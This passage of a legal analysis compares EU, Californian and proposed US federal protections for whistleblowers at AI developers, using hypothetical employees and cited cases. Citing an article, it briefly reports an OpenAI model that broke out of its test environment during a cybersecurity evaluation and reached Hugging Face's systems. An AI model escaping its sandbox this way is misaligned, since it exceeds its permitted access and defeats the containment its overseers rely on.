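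She could claim most of her losses from the subsidiary alone, because it dismissed her and the units that never vested are part of the damage from that dismissal. Even on the highest valuation, she could claim the full €705,000 in salary and unvested units this way. Only her claim for the vested units, worth up to €480,000, depends on the parent, and she might recover even that sum locally if the plan cancelled them because of the dismissal. If the parent cancelled them because she refused to sign the exit agreement, the subsidiary will argue that it was not responsible for the cancellation.

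A subsidiary can also run out of money, as the Swiss company in the *ROI* case did. If the judgment is also against the parent, the whistleblower can enforce it against the parent's assets in the EU, such as its shares in the subsidiary or payments that European customers owe it.

### A remote worker on a US contract

Another engineer lives in Lisbon and tests models from home for a Californian developer that has no EU subsidiary. Her contract specifies arbitration in San Francisco and Californian law, under which employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason.

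Her position is simpler in one respect, because the American company is plainly her employer. Under Article 21, she can sue it in Portugal if she habitually works there. EAPIL's *Court of Justice of the EU on the Concept of Habitual Place* (2021) discusses a 2021 case in which the Court of Justice applied the employment rules even to a worker who had signed a contract but never received any work. In such a case, the agreed place of work is decisive. A new hire whose offer the company withdraws after she reports something would therefore be in a stronger position if her contract named Lisbon as her place of work instead of saying "remote".

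Article 8 of Rome I also preserves the Portuguese whistleblower rules, unless her contract is more closely connected with another country. The company would argue that it is, since her managers, colleagues and pay all come from California. Under *Schlecker* (2013), judges should look especially at where the employee pays tax and has social security cover. If she pays both in Portugal, the company's argument should fail. Its argument is stronger if it has kept her on an American payroll and health plan. The Government Accountability Project gave Portugal no marks for either the burden of proof or interim relief, so the Portuguese rules would not be ideal for her even if they applied.

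Companies without a local office often engage such workers as contractors. The Directive also protects the self-employed, but the employment rules in Brussels I Recast and Rome I do not, so a real freelancer is bound by the choice of Californian law unless she can rely on Article 9 of Rome I. *Ingmar* is a closer precedent for her than for the engineer in Dublin, because the agent in that case was self-employed. If the developer directs her daily work, a court may treat her as an employee whatever the contract calls her. The same applies to a worker whom a payroll company formally hires in Portugal and assigns to the developer, since the *ROI* test depends on who directs the work.

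An employee is in a weak position when she tries to collect an award from a US developer with no EU subsidiary, because she has to find the developer's assets in Europe or go to an American court. The AI Act requires non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but the representative deals with regulators and does not owe staff their pay.

### A US employee who reports to the AI Office

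The European Commission has a confidential online tool that insiders at AI developers can use to report breaches, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Suppose a risk analyst in San Francisco uses it to report that her employer released a model in the EU without the assessment that Article 55 requires.

An American employed in California who reports to an EU body seems to qualify under the text of the Directive, because such reports count and Article 4 does not require people to work in the EU. The argument against this is that Article 4 takes the word "worker" from the EU's rules on free movement, and the word does not naturally describe her. But the list in Article 4 is introduced by "at least", so this does not exclude her.

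A bigger problem is that she can enforce rights under the Directive only through a national law and a court. Under Rome I, Californian law governs her contract. Brussels I Recast gives her no court in the EU, and no member state has an obvious reason to apply its statute to a dismissal in San Francisco. She can expect the AI Office to keep her name confidential but to do little else for her. According to Digital Watch, Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative compares this to the position of American regulators, who accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them. Her position would improve if an EU company in the group retaliated against her, for example by withdrawing a transfer to Dublin.

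She therefore has to look to American law for protection. California's AI safety law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It bars developers of the most capable models from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The California Legislature removed protection for contractors before passing the law.

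SB 53 covers the analyst's job but not her report to a European regulator. It protects disclosures only to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with power to investigate. Federal trade-secrets law likewise gives immunity for confidential disclosures to American officials and to lawyers, but not to the European Commission, so the company could sue her for sending the Commission documents that she could have sent in confidence to American officials.

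She would be safer sending the same facts to the attorney general as well. She needs reasonable cause to believe that they show either a breach of SB 53, such as the company ignoring its own published safety framework, or a substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. If the company then dismissed her and said it was only because of the European report, a court would have to decide whether talking to a foreign regulator is a legitimate reason for dismissal, a question SB 53 does not address.

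The high threshold leaves out many concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. Concerns like hers would probably fall short of SB 53's definition, however serious they were.

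The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would cover much more. Senator Charles Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect reports of AI-related breaches of federal law, of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and of a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill is wider than the Directive in one respect, because the danger need not break any rule. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They think it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

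The bill also protects reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying an American one. The analyst could argue that this includes the AI Office, but her employer would answer that Congress normally means domestic agencies, which seems the more likely reading.

| | The Directive | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors |
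| What the employee proves | A report and a detriment | That the report contributed to the retaliation | The same as SB 53 |
| What the employer proves | Duly justified grounds | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway | The same as SB 53 |
| Interim orders | As national law provides | Yes, if there is reasonable cause to believe the law was broken | Disputed |
| Waivers | Banned, including pre-dispute arbitration | Contracts may not prevent protected disclosures; silent on arbitration | Banned, including forced arbitration |

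The Directive requires less proof from the whistleblower at the start, but the American rules then require more from the employer. The analyst would have to show that her report was a contributing factor, which the Dublin engineer would not. Her employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it had "legitimate, independent reasons". California has applied this standard to whistleblowers in general since 2003, as its Supreme Court explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* The federal bill reaches the same standard by adopting the burden of proof from an aviation safety statute. A company that had both a good reason and a retaliatory motive would find it harder to win in California than in Munich.

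SB 53 is also stronger on interim relief than the Directive, which requires it only "as appropriate". Under SB 53, the judge must weigh the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The federal bill is less clear. AIWI, Koch's organisation, reads it as giving relief only to a whistleblower who has already won, and proposes adding injunctions. The bill borrows its procedure from the aviation statute, which provides for early reinstatement, so the Labor Department might be able to order it. But the bill makes an exception to that procedure for its own list of remedies, which includes reinstatement and double back pay for whistleblowers who prevail.

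The bans on waivers differ most on arbitration. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent a disclosure and requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, a notice the Directive does not require in an exit agreement. But SB 53 does not restrict arbitration clauses, and a state could hardly do so, because federal arbitration law overrides state rules that single them out. Congress can make an exception, and the federal bill would do so in words very close to Article 24 of the Directive. Both texts seem to derive from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which voids waivers by any "agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". The Directive has a comma after "policy", which may explain why "form" appears, puzzlingly, as a separate item in its list.

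Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain in mid-November, with control of Congress about to change. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 lapse and have to be reintroduced.

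SB 53 may also be vulnerable. Under its own terms it gives way to federal law, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a successful lawsuit could leave the analyst with California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of breaches of American law but not of the AI Act.
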